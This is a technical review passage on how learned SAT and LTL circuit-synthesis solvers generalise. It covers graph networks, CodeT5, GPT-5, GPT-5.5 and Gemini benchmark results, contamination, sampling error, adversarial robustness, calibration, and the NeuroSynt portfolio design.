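Researchers can test learned solvers for Boolean satisfiability more broadly, because they have generators for many families of problem. In *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) trained graph networks on the same kind of random problems as NeuroSAT and tested them on other families. The networks only had to predict whether each problem was satisfiable. The generated families contain equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems, so guessing scores 50%.

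Fu and colleagues trained one kind of network on eight different subsets of the training problems. The table gives the lowest and highest scores.

| Test family | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random problems with three variables per clause | 88–94% |
| Artificial problems that imitate the popularity and similarity patterns of industrial ones | 87–95% |
| Artificial problems that imitate the communities in industrial ones | 64–76% |
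| Finding a small set of nodes that covers every edge of a graph | 56–66% |
| Finding a small set of nodes adjacent to all the others | 55–65% |
| Finding a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected | 49–57% |
| Colouring a graph | 48–60% |
| Finding a symmetry of a graph | 47–54% |

The networks transferred well to one other random family and to one of the families that imitate industrial problems, but hardly at all to clique, colouring and symmetry problems, even though every problem in the table is a list of clauses in the same format, with the same definition of a solution. A solver's success on one unfamiliar family would have been a poor guide to its performance on another.

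This result need not contradict NeuroSAT's earlier success on satisfiable problems about small graphs, because the two tests measured different things. Selsam and colleagues ran the network for many iterations and looked for a correct solution, whereas Fu and colleagues included unsatisfiable problems and asked whether each problem was satisfiable. Most of the networks also differed between the tests, though NeuroSAT itself averaged only 65% to 69% across the unfamiliar families in the newer one. A long enough search can find a solution in an unfamiliar family even if the features the network learned to associate with satisfiability are useless there. This is mildly encouraging for synthesis, where the networks have to produce a circuit and can try several.

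Fu and colleagues found that networks tended somewhat to do better on problem families whose structure resembled their training data, but with exceptions. When they trained NeuroSAT on random problems with about 4.7 clauses per variable, it scored 95.5% at that ratio and 99.4% at a ratio of 6. The problems most like the training data were also the hardest, and their difficulty affected the score more than their similarity to the training data did.

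Fu and colleagues' most extreme result came from testing a network on the same family of problems it was trained on. As a classical solver searches, it derives extra clauses that follow logically from the original ones, so adding them to a problem doesn't change its solutions. Fu and colleagues added such clauses to the training problems, which lengthened them by about 16% on average. The resulting network correctly classified 99.9% of random three-variable problems with the extra clauses and 50.0% without them. It had probably learned to spot signs of a contradiction in the added clauses, and so depended on work the classical solver had already done.

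## General-purpose language models on competition specifications

Unlike the circuit networks discussed so far, general-purpose language models are trained on a large amount of public text and code, which probably includes hardware designs, logic textbooks and perhaps the competition library itself. The best of these models now solve far more of the library than the small circuit networks do, but it is harder to know how well they would do on unpublished specifications.

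### Fine-tuning CodeT5

*Neural Circuit Synthesis with Pre-trained Language Models* (Schmitt, Cosler and Finkbeiner, 2023) was an early step in this direction. It further trained CodeT5, a model pre-trained on program code and its documentation, on the 2021 synthesis dataset. The version used was fairly small, with about 60 million parameters. It had neither of the features designed for the specialised network. CodeT5 takes the whole formula as one string instead of first processing each property separately, and it uses ordinary position codes instead of tree codes.

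| Test set | Specialised network, beam size 1 | CodeT5, beam size 1 | Specialised network, beam size 16 | CodeT5, beam size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator as the training data | 53.6% | 58.9% | 79.9% | 83.6% |
| SYNTCOMP 2020, within size limits | 51.9% | 50.3% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| Specifications on which Strix timed out | 11.7% | 12.4% | 30.1% | 34.4% |
| Smart Home, within size limits | 22.9% | 31.8% | 40.0% | 54.5% |

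At beam size 16, CodeT5 did better than the earlier networks on all four sets. Its lead was about four percentage points on the first three. The larger lead on Smart Home was only about three specifications, and at beam size 8 CodeT5 was behind on that set, with 36.4% against 44.8%. CodeT5 also needed less training, with about 2.6 million examples (counting repeats) compared with at least 7.7 million for the earlier networks.

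The paper concludes that pre-training can make up for not building the structure of formulas into the network. This is reasonable for specifications of sizes seen in training, where processing each property separately had improved the specialised network's results by about ten points. But Hahn and colleagues had found that tree codes helped only on formulas longer than those in training, and none of these four test sets exceeds the training limits on size. The paper also does not report training the same architecture from scratch, so some of the gain could come from the architecture or the number of parameters.

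### GPT-5 with a single attempt

Large language models can attempt synthesis without special training. Egolf and colleagues tested whether they can do it on their own, so they gave the models no feedback on wrong answers. They used only the 433 specifications from SYNTCOMP 2025 that the library marks as realizable, to avoid confusing the models with unrealizable ones. GPT-5 got one attempt at each, with its reasoning set to "medium" and a limit of 16,384 output tokens, including the reasoning. It wrote circuits in AIGER in one run and in SMV, the input language of the model checker nuXmv, in another. SMV lets a designer name the variables and give a formula for each one's next value.

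Ltlsynt solved 396 of the specifications, 354 of them with a circuit that nuXmv could confirm in time. GPT-5 did much worse, for several reasons:

| Outcome for GPT-5 | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Verified as correct | 229 | 150 |
| Ran out of tokens | 72 | 90 |
| Invalid syntax | 51 | 145 |
| Violated the specification | 40 | 48 |
| Model checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

GPT-5's score counts only verified circuits, so its 229 is best compared with ltlsynt's 354. ltlsynt's other 42 circuits are correct by construction, but GPT-5's 41 unchecked circuits may not be correct. The model checker proved only 40 of GPT-5's SMV answers wrong, while three times as many specifications failed because GPT-5 ran out of tokens or produced invalid syntax. Of the well-formed SMV designs on which the model checker reached a result, 85% were correct. The score therefore depends heavily on the token limit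 and the output format. Changing the format alone raised it from 150 to 229.

Egolf and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They let it try repeatedly for ten minutes per specification, but it solved only 50 in SMV and 4 in AIGER. The two models together added just five specifications to the 396 that ltlsynt solved. Ltlsynt averaged 4.6 seconds per solved specification, compared with 107 for GPT-5 in SMV.

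LTL synthesis was the exception among the four kinds of synthesis in the study:

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits from LTL | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Functions that meet a logical constraint and follow a given grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Missing parts of recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

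On the other three tasks, GPT-5 did about as well as the symbolic tools. One likely reason is that the answers are short, averaging about 70 tokens for the protocols and 87 for the recursive functions, whereas a circuit may need a line for every gate. GPT-5 may also have filled in some of the protocol answers from memory. Those problems remove expressions from seven protocols, including two versions of Raft, a widely published method for keeping copies of data consistent.

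### GPT-5.5 on the whole library

Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* reached a much more favourable conclusion about language models. It tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at their highest reasoning setting, on all 1,586 specifications. For each specification, the language model wrote a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language, for either the system or the environment. If the model checker found a counterexample, the language model received it and tried again, up to twice.

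| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

In the 2025 competition, ltlsynt came first with 1,297 specifications solved, and the symbolic solver SemML was second with 1,295. GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the library with feedback, compared with 82% for ltlsynt. The models also had to do slightly more than the competition requires, because it accepts a verdict alone for unrealizable specifications.

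However, a stronger symbolic solver than the competition winner is available. *SemML 2.0* reports results on 1,585 of these specifications, with half an hour for each. Strix solved 1,330, while the new version of SemML solved 1,375, or 1,392 in a faster mode that produces larger circuits. GPT-5.5's first attempt therefore only ties with the best symbolic result, though after two rounds of feedback it still leads by 75 specifications.

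GPT-5.5 with feedback also solved some specifications that the symbolic tools did not. The four tools in that comparison left 128 specifications unsolved, so together they solved 1,457. GPT-5.5 with feedback solved 1,467. Its test included one extra specification, so it must have solved at least nine that all four tools missed. The true number could be much higher, since GPT-5.5 probably failed on some specifications that the tools solved.

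### What changed between the two studies

The main results table in *Natural Synthesis* lists the earlier GPT-5 result as 229 of 1,586 specifications, which would be 14%. But Egolf and colleagues attempted only 433, so GPT-5's success rate was 53%. The text of *Natural Synthesis* says that the two studies differ substantially, but a reader who looks only at the table would greatly overestimate the improvement.

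*Natural Synthesis* attributes its different conclusion to four changes: it includes unrealizable specifications, asks for Verilog, gives the models counterexamples and allows more reasoning. It also uses a newer model, GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5. Nobody has reported running GPT-5 in the new setup or GPT-5.5 in the old one, so the separate effects of the model and the setup are unknown, though the published numbers narrow them down.

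- **Feedback** explains little of GPT-5.5's score, because it solved 1,392 specifications before receiving any. Feedback helped Gemini more, adding 162.
- **A larger reasoning budget** can't explain the whole difference either. If GPT-5 had solved all 72 specifications on which it ran out of tokens in SMV, it would have reached 70%. GPT-5.5 at its own "medium" setting solved 81% of the full library with an average of 3,450 reasoning tokens, while GPT-5 averaged 8,930 output tokens.
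- **Unrealizable specifications** may be easier, but GPT-5.5 also did well on realizable ones. Its 1,392 first-attempt solutions include 640 for realizable specifications. Even if all 194 of its failures were realizable too, it would have solved 77% of the realizable specifications.

Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the newer model and Verilog. The competition's specification for a 27-client completion detector shows why Verilog helps. The detector raises an output once every client has reported that it has finished, then starts again. The Verilog design in *Natural Synthesis* is about twenty lines long. It stores the reports in one 27-bit register and uses a single operator to check whether every bit is on. A direct translation into AIGER needs 27 latches and about 80 AND gates, each on its own line with the right numbers. The SMV prompt that Egolf and colleagues used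 allowed only Boolean variables, so GPT-5 would have had to write a separate update rule for each client.

The input is also compact. The models in both studies received specifications in TLSF, the competition's own format, where one line can state a requirement for every client from 0 to n − 1. The detector's specification is therefore as long for 2 clients as for 27. The specialised networks received the expanded formula, which grows with the number of clients, and Cosler and colleagues' network had names for only fifteen inputs. The language models thus avoid much of the difficulty that long formulas caused the earlier networks.

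### The effect of more reasoning

*Natural Synthesis* also varied how much the models reason before they answer. The table covers first attempts on all 1,586 specifications.

| Model | Setting | Average reasoning tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0 | 123 |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| GPT-5.5 | Extra high | 6,892 | 1,392 |
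| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 1,082 | 630 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 3,490 | 903 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 14,841 | 1,193 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 8% of the library. Cosler and colleagues' 15-million-parameter network, which also writes its circuit without intermediate steps, solved 35% of the smaller 2022 library. The two libraries differ, and the small network was trained specifically for the task, but GPT-5.5's advantage clearly depends on reasoning. The first thousand reasoning tokens made by far the largest difference.

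*Natural Synthesis* describes the later gains as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of reasoning adds about the same number of solutions. This fits Gemini well, which gains about 160 solutions per doubling between the low and medium settings and about 140 between medium and high. GPT-5.5's gains shrink faster, from about 215 per doubling to 144 and then 38. Some slowdown is unavoidable as the number of solved specifications approaches the size of the library. Model-checking timeouts probably also lower the score, since *Natural Synthesis* attributes a significant share of the unsolved specifications to them.

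The specialised networks can use more computation on a problem only by generating more candidates. Reasoning models can work for longer on a single candidate, and they adjust the amount of computation to the problem. At the highest setting, GPT-5.5 uses an average of 6,892 tokens, with a standard deviation of 5,342. That average is not much computation for a current model, but calls can be slow, and GPT-5.5 takes about four minutes on one difficult specification.

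### Families with an adjustable size

*Natural Synthesis* identified 57 families of competition specifications with adjustable size and tested each at the largest size used in the competition. SemML and ltlsynt each solved 19 of the 57. Without feedback, Gemini solved an average of 38.3 over three runs, and GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41.0.

Increasing the parameter seems to lower the models' solve rate much less than that of the symbolic tools. GPT-5.5 solved 88% of the full library at the first attempt and 72% of these large specifications, while ltlsynt fell from 82% to 33%. This makes sense if the same idea works at every size. A designer who understands the completion detector for 3 clients can easily write one for 27, but a symbolic solver has to solve a much larger game.

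However, the test favours the models. The organisers enlarge a family once symbolic tools find it easy, so the largest parameter values tend to lie near or beyond those tools' limits. A low symbolic score is therefore partly a result of how the specifications were selected, as it is for those chosen because Strix timed out. *Natural Synthesis* also doesn't give the models' scores on the smallest members of the same 57 families, which would show directly how much accuracy the models lose as the parameter grows.

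In a harder version of the test, the model must write one Verilog design that works for every value of the parameter n. This problem, called parameterised synthesis, is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. *Natural Synthesis* counted a problem as solved if the design passed the model checker at the tested values of n, up to the largest in the competition, because no automatic method can in general prove such a design correct for every n.

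| Model | Largest value only, no feedback | One design for every n, no feedback | One design for every n, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 of 57 | 35.0 of 57 | 38.3 of 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0 of 57 | 35.7 of 57 | 35.7 of 57 |

The models solved only three to five fewer families when they had to cover every n, and feedback made up the difference for Gemini. In most of the families they could solve, they had apparently found a construction that does not depend on the size. This differs from the generalisation tested on the small networks, which had to produce a new circuit for each larger formula. Here the model writes one general design, and ordinary hardware tools expand it to the required size.

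The families also make the overall scores less informative. The library contains the completion detector at ten sizes, so a model that finds the right approach can solve ten of the 1,586 specifications with it. The library therefore has far fewer than 1,586 independent problems, and a model's success rate on new kinds of device could differ from 92% by considerably more than the number of specifications suggests.

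### Public specifications and unknown training data

Outsiders can tell whether a specification is out of distribution for the specialised networks, whose training data are public, but they can't do so with any confidence for GPT-5.5 or Gemini. *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019) lists maintaining a challenging public library among the competition's aims, so these models could have seen the competition specifications in training. By contrast, the machine-learning part of SemML was trained only on synthetic data, not on competition specifications.

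A language model might have seen a competition specification in training, along with a label stating whether it is realizable or a working circuit for it, or it might have seen only a textbook design for a similar device. Engineers also know textbook designs, and that knowledge should carry over to new specifications, but remembering the label or circuit for one particular file would not. The presence of test material in training data, called contamination, doesn't invalidate the model's solutions, because a wrong circuit would still fail the model checker. It could, however, make the success rate a poor guide to how the model would do on a new specification.

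*Natural Synthesis* removed all comments, descriptions and titles from the files, which keeps a model from reading the verdict or a hint about the design there. A model could still recognise the formula itself. The printed version of the completion detector also keeps the signal names "finished" and "allFinished", from which a reader can guess most of what the device should do. Engineers usually choose meaningful names, so a model that uses them could still be useful in practice. But the specialised networks had to work with names like i3 and o0, so their scores came from the logic alone.

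Three results suggest that the models do not simply recall finished circuits:

- GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications without reasoning. If it had memorised hundreds of circuits, it should have been able to write more of them down straight away, though reasoning might also help it to recall them or translate them into Verilog.
- It solved at least nine specifications that four symbolic tools could not solve, so published solutions to those are less likely to exist. It could still have seen solutions to smaller members of the same families.
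- Gemini solved about 32 of the 57 large family members from newly written English descriptions, so it does not depend on the exact text of the public files.

Direct recall therefore probably explains only a small part of the scores. It is harder to rule out that the models' training data covers these families of device unusually well, because people have discussed them for years. If so, the models might do worse on an equally difficult specification for an unfamiliar device, and none of the published scores measures how much worse.

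### Fresh tests

Researchers could replace the signal names in existing specifications with neutral ones and shuffle the order of the requirements, neither of which affects the underlying problem. SMT-COMP (2025), a competition for solvers that handle logical formulas about numbers and data structures, already scrambles its benchmarks. A large drop in accuracy would show that a model relies on names or familiar wording. Steady accuracy would be weaker evidence that the model generalises, because a strong model could recognise an arbiter under any names.

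Changing a guarantee so that the correct verdict flips would be a better test of recall. A model that repeats the verdict it remembers would then be wrong, while one that works through the logic should notice the change. It would also be easy to test specification families at parameter values above any in the library, at least where model checking is still feasible. But both tests would still use familiar kinds of device.

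Testing a model on unfamiliar devices requires unpublished specifications, and other competitions have ways of providing these. The Model Checking Contest, where tools analyse models of concurrent systems, included five "surprise models" in 2025 (Kordon, 2025). The Confluence Competition's *CoCo 2026 Results* (2026) include an award for the tool that solved the most problems tagged as "secret" in earlier editions. SYNTCOMP could similarly withhold a few families of specifications each year until after the contest. Unfamiliar specifications can reveal problems in symbolic tools too. According to *SemML 2.0*, new specifications in the 2025 competition triggered an easily fixed crash in the previous version of SemML.

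Dates offer another way to check whether the model could have seen the specifications in training. *Natural Synthesis* uses a GPT-5.5 snapshot from 23 April 2026, whose training data can't include specifications written after that date. SYNT scheduled the SYNTCOMP 2026 results for 25 July, and if that edition added specifications written after the snapshot, researchers could test the same snapshot on them. They could also split the existing scores by the year each specification entered the library. A lower success rate on recent additions could be a sign that the model had seen older ones in training, but newer specifications may also be harder, so researchers would need to compare the drop with that of a symbolic solver.

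## What an accuracy figure says about reliability

An engineer can reasonably expect a network that scores 84.2% on a held-out test to solve about 84 of the next 100 specifications only if they come from the same source as the test. The score estimates the average success rate on specifications from that source, so common kinds count for more than rare ones. The estimate can be wrong by chance, and even the exact average may not be the figure the engineer needs.

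### Sampling error

Schmitt and colleagues held out 25,000 generated specifications for testing. With a sample of that size, a score of 78.7% has a sampling error of only about half a percentage point in either direction.

Smart Home is much smaller. Its published scores imply about ten successes in 21 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 68%. The network would solve about six of 21 on average if its true rate were 28%, and about 14 if it were 68%. Ten is close to the most that chance could plausibly produce at the lower rate and the fewest at the higher one.

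The same network solved 98 of the 145 small competition specifications, or 67.6%, which gives an interval of 60% to 75% that overlaps the Smart Home interval. If the network were equally good at both sets, a gap of 20 points or more would turn up by chance somewhat less than one time in ten. The Smart Home result is therefore only weak evidence that unfamiliar patterns lower the network's accuracy.

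A perfect score also leaves some doubt, which can be estimated with the "rule of three". A solver that fails on a share p of specifications has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n tests in a row. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n successes and no failures, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 successes, the limit is 1%. A perfect score on 21 Smart Home specifications would still have been compatible with a failure rate of 13%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, 19 times the size of the competition library.

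### Families of similar specifications

These calculations treat each specification as an independent draw, but the competition library contains families of specifications, and a solver that finds the right construction for one family will probably solve most of its members.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If every family has m members, and ρ is the correlation between a solver's results on two members of one family, then n specifications carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt, or 87.8%. The margin of error depends heavily on ρ:

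| Assumption | Equivalent number of independent specifications | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 1,586 | ±1.6 points |
| Families of ten, correlation 0.5 | 288 | ±3.8 points |
| Families of ten, correlation 1 | 159 | ±5.1 points |

The families of ten are only an illustration, since real families vary in size and some specifications belong to none. Even the widest margin is valid only if the families are a random sample of the devices engineers want, but the library contains whatever people chose to submit.

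Dependence between problems matters even more when the count is small. Of the 20 novel solves that Cosler and colleagues report, 17 are arbiters for three clients with different delays. A single trick could account for all 17, so the result is closer to three or four independent successes than to 20.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing one member of each family, as *Natural Synthesis* does with the largest members of 57 families. GPT-5.5 solved 41.0 of them on average, or 72%, with an interval of about 59% to 82%. Since the largest members are unusually hard, this figure can't replace the 87.8%, but the width of its interval better indicates how much the score might change with a different collection of families. Researchers can also keep every specification and resample whole families when calculating the interval.

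Language models add further variation because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Over three runs, GPT-5.5's score on the 57 families had a standard deviation of 2.6 families, about the same as its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.0 against 38.3).

### When the mix of specifications changes

A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't help if the engineer's specifications come from a different source. How much worse can the error rate get? Let P(x) be the probability of specification x in the test and Q(x) its probability in use. Suppose that no specification is more than B times as frequent in use as in testing, so Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every x. Let e(x) be 1 if the solver fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. Then

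error in use = Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) e(x) = B × tested error.

The network of Cosler and colleagues fails on 15.8% of its held-out specifications. With B = 3, the bound on its error rate in use is 47.4%, which it would reach if all the specifications it fails on became three times as common. Once B exceeds about 6.3, the bound passes 100% and is useless. The bound is much more useful for solvers that rarely fail. For a solver with a tested error of 0.1%, B = 3 still guarantees an error of at most 0.3%.

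The inequality also gives a minimum for B, which is the error in use divided by the tested error. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT on logic problems from one sampler and tested it on problems from another, its error on six-step problems rose from 4.5% to 42.7%. Some six-step problems must therefore be at least nine times as common under the second sampler as under the first, even though both samplers can produce the same problems.

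None of this applies to specifications that the test could never have contained, because P(x) is zero for them and no finite B satisfies the condition (the support shift discussed earlier). For example, the generator stops at ten guarantees, so the 84.2% accuracy puts no limit on the network's error rate for specifications with fifteen. The network could fail on all of these, so if they make up a tenth of what engineers submit, the bound on the total error rises by ten percentage points.

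Nobody can measure B for individual formulas, because almost every long formula occurs at most once in any sample. It is more practical to sort specifications into groups, such as short and long, and measure the error in each. Suppose a solver fails on 10% of short specifications and 40% of long ones, and 20% of the test specifications are long. Its test error is 16%. If 60% of the specifications in use are long, B is 3 and the bound is 48%, but weighting the two error rates by how common each group is in use gives an estimate of 28%. The estimate is more useful than the bound, but it assumes that the long specifications in use are no harder than the long ones in the test.

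### Best-of-k scores

Many of the published scores, such as those for beam size 16, give the solver several attempts. Language-model researchers use pass@k in a similar way, for the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. The 2021 network's scores rise with the number of candidates:

| Test set | 1 candidate | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out specifications | 53.1% | 69.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% |
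| Small competition specifications | 51.7% | 60.7% | 63.4% | 67.6% |
| Specifications on which Strix timed out | 12.6% | 20.8% | 26.1% | 31.1% |

A user gets the 78.7% accuracy only by using a model checker to find a correct candidate among the sixteen. On the held-out set, an average of 4.6 of the sixteen are correct, so a user who picked one at random would get a working circuit 29% of the time. Taking the single candidate from a beam of size 1 would raise this to 53.1%.

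With the checker, the other 21.3% of specifications remain unsolved, but the user is never given a wrong circuit, at least if every check finishes. A user who takes a single candidate without checking it gets a wrong circuit for 46.9% of specifications and cannot tell which ones.

How a score will grow with k is also hard to predict, because more attempts help only on problems that the solver sometimes gets right. If each candidate had an independent 12.6% chance of solving each timed-out specification, sixteen candidates would solve 88% of them, but the network solved 31.1%. Either its chance is far below 12.6% on most of these specifications, or the candidates in a beam tend to share mistakes.

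Comparisons between solvers therefore need the same k. Cosler and colleagues' example configuration uses a beam size of 32, so their 84.2% may come from twice as many candidates as the older network's 78.7%. Similarly, GPT-5.5 succeeds on 87.8% of first attempts and reaches 92% after two rounds of feedback, but the 92% is a result for the model and a checker together.

### Small changes that break a solver

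A solver can have high average accuracy and still fail on problems almost identical to ones it solves. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler et al., 2021) searches for such problems by making small changes designed to mislead a particular network. It uses only changes after which the correct answer is known, so a classical solver isn't needed to relabel the altered problems. For instance, a satisfiable Boolean problem stays satisfiable if every clause keeps at least one literal (a variable or its negation) that agrees with a known solution, so an attacker can alter the other literals.

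Geisler and colleagues attacked networks for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. They inserted a few cities where they could work out the new shortest tour, choosing positions that made the network's tour differ from it as much as possible. They argue that the usual tests of learned solvers are too optimistic because most datasets cover only a simpler part of the problem and probably contain spurious features, which are patterns that happen to go with the right answer.

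Training a network on attacked problems can help a lot, at least for routing. In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) attacked a solver called POMO in a different way, by moving the cities. The table shows how much longer, on average, POMO's tours through 100 cities are than the optimal ones.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Attacked problems |
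|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 0.144% | 35.803% |
| One model, trained on attacked problems | 0.365% | 0.330% |
| Three models, trained separately on attacked problems | 0.255% | 0.243% |
| Three models, trained together | 0.118% | 0.217% |

In the last version, a small network learns to assign each training problem to the models that will benefit from it. The attacks during training also target whichever model currently does best. All the rows with three models are best-of-three scores, but choosing the best answer here doesn't require a model checker, because measuring a tour is trivial. The test uses the same attack as training, so the near-perfect scores don't show that these solvers would resist a different one.

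Geisler and colleagues had argued that a sufficiently expressive network can become robust without losing ordinary accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that a single model did lose some, which they attribute mainly to its limited capacity. Their combined training also helped with cities from an unfamiliar distribution, which they call "rotation", reducing the gap from 0.471% to 0.193%, while training one model on attacked problems increased it to 0.640%. Robustness to small changes and generalisation to new sources can therefore improve together, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several other attacks and defences, including training that adjusts the difficulty of problems to the solver's current ability.

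Classical solvers also have weak spots. *ROCO* (Lu et al., 2023) searched for hard problems for 14 combinations of solver and task, and found that the performance of leading solvers such as Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, can drop by more than 20% under a time limit. But a symbolic synthesis tool usually times out on a hard problem, whereas an unchecked network may return a wrong circuit.

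This matters for circuit design even though nobody there is trying to fool the solver. Designers revise specifications one requirement at a time, so they regularly produce near-copies of specifications the network has already solved. A solver that fails after a small edit would be frustrating to use even if its average accuracy were high.

LTL synthesis would be easy to test in the same way. A circuit that satisfies a specification still satisfies it after someone deletes a guarantee or adds an assumption. Researchers could make many such edits to a solved specification and record how often the network fails, knowing that a correct circuit always exists. For unrealizable specifications, they could add guarantees or delete assumptions, since the environment's counter-strategy would still win.

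### Confidence scores and conformal prediction

A success rate describes a set of answers, but a user wants to know whether one particular answer is correct. The position paper *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) makes this point and adds that a high confidence score is not a certificate of correctness. Confidence scores would still be useful if they were reliably lower for inputs the solver can't handle.

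A language model's stated confidence is only a partial guide to whether its answers are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence is strongly related to accuracy, especially for reasoning models, but that overconfidence grows as tasks get harder. Training a model to report its confidence accurately doesn't fully solve the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the average confidence of a model trained this way exceeded its accuracy by 29 points on an unfamiliar reasoning test, 52 points on an unfamiliar test of factual questions, and 23 points on a hard mathematics test that counted as familiar. The paper's own training method substantially reduces these gaps.

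Other recent methods carry over to new tasks to some extent. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Training on mathematics also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though calibration on unfamiliar tasks remains challenging, according to the paper. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated a method on some languages and tested it on others. The method's calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. None of these papers tests circuits, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect in synthesis.

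Conformal prediction methods turn any confidence score into a statistical guarantee. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies them to reasoning models. The model answers a question several times, and the score is the winning answer's share of the vote, with better-looking chains of reasoning counting for more. The system declines to answer if the score is below a threshold, which is set using calibration questions with known answers. For example, to limit confident errors to 10% with 199 calibration questions, the threshold must allow at most 19 wrong answers on them, because (19 + 1)/200 is 10%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method declined fewer than 5% of questions and got 90.1% of the rest right, while majority voting got 82.3% of all questions right.

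The guarantee is an average over all questions and all possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports that, with a large calibration set, a standard conformal method slightly misses its target for about half of the possible sets. More importantly, the guarantee holds only if the questions in calibration and in use come from the same distribution. If the questions that a system answers confidently but wrongly became three times as common in use, a 10% rate of confident errors would rise to 30%.

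Researchers can also correct for a known shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains the usual method, which weights each calibration example by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio that B limits in the bound above. The guarantee then holds for the new distribution if only the mix of inputs has changed and the ratio is known. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that this can fail badly when the ratio has no upper limit or has to be estimated, because a few examples with huge weights determine the threshold. It proposes limiting the weights and aiming for a slightly stricter target. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of specification that is absent from the calibration set.

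Conformal prediction can thus help when familiar inputs change moderately, or when there are enough labelled examples from the new source to recalibrate. Synthesis has the advantage that a model checker can label these examples by checking whether each proposed circuit is correct. When the check finishes, the user doesn't need a confidence score for that circuit. A score would be more useful for deciding whether to try the network, or what to do with a circuit when the check doesn't finish in time. The voting method would also need changes, because two correct circuits can look completely different and would split the vote.

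### What generalisation tests can establish

Some conclusions don't depend on the test being a representative sample. A single verified circuit proves that a network can solve that specification, wherever the specification came from. Even if most of the novel solves belong to one family, they show that a network can succeed where all the classical tools in the comparison failed, though not how often it will.

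Tests are also good at showing that one design beats another. Two solvers that attempt the same specifications face the same families and the same shift, so only the specifications that one solves and the other doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose one solver gets 50 of 100 right and another gets 58, and they differ on only 12 specifications, ten of which the second solves. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, even though their separate confidence intervals overlap widely. But the ranking may not hold for specifications from another source. In Voigt and colleagues' experiment with arithmetic programs, the network that did best on one test did worst on the other two.

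Researchers can see where performance starts to fall if they report scores by size or difficulty as well as overall. An engineer with a 20-property specification learns more from the score on specifications of about that size than from an average over all sizes. To detect a drop from 84% to 74% between two groups reliably, researchers need about 250 specifications in each group, and more if the specifications come in families of related problems. Large specifications are usually the scarcest in a test set, but researchers can generate as many synthetic ones as they need.

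## Checking, repair and fallback when the learned solver meets unfamiliar input

An engineer doesn't have to rely on a network's accuracy alone, because other tools can check its answers or take over when it fails. A synthesis tool can use a learned component in three ways:

- The component proposes whole circuits, and a model checker accepts or rejects them.
- It suggests where a symbolic solver should search next, and the solver still proves the final answer.
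- It picks which solver to run on a given specification.

With any of these designs, a sound checker or solver prevents wrong circuits from reaching the user, provided the check is set up correctly. When specifications are unfamiliar, the tool solves fewer of them or takes longer, to a degree that depends on the design.

### How NeuroSynt combines a network with a symbolic solver

NeuroSynt is the portfolio solver that Cosler and colleagues built around their 2024 network. A portfolio solver runs several methods on the same problem and uses whichever answer works. NeuroSynt handles a specification as follows:

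1. A converter translates the competition's file format into a list of assumptions and guarantees in LTL.
2. The network and a symbolic solver, such as Strix or BoSy, start work at the same time.
3. The network writes one or more candidate circuits, and a model checker tests them.
4. The user receives the first correct circuit from either side, or waits for both.

The network and the symbolic solver run in parallel, so a network failure does not delay the symbolic solver's answer. It wastes only the hardware time that the network used.

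On the 1,075 competition specifications from 2022, pairing the network with Strix solved 31 more than Strix alone, and pairing it with BoSy solved 152 more than BoSy alone. The gain depends heavily on the partner. Strix solved more than twice as many specifications as the network, while BoSy, given two minutes per specification, solved 347, slightly fewer than the network.

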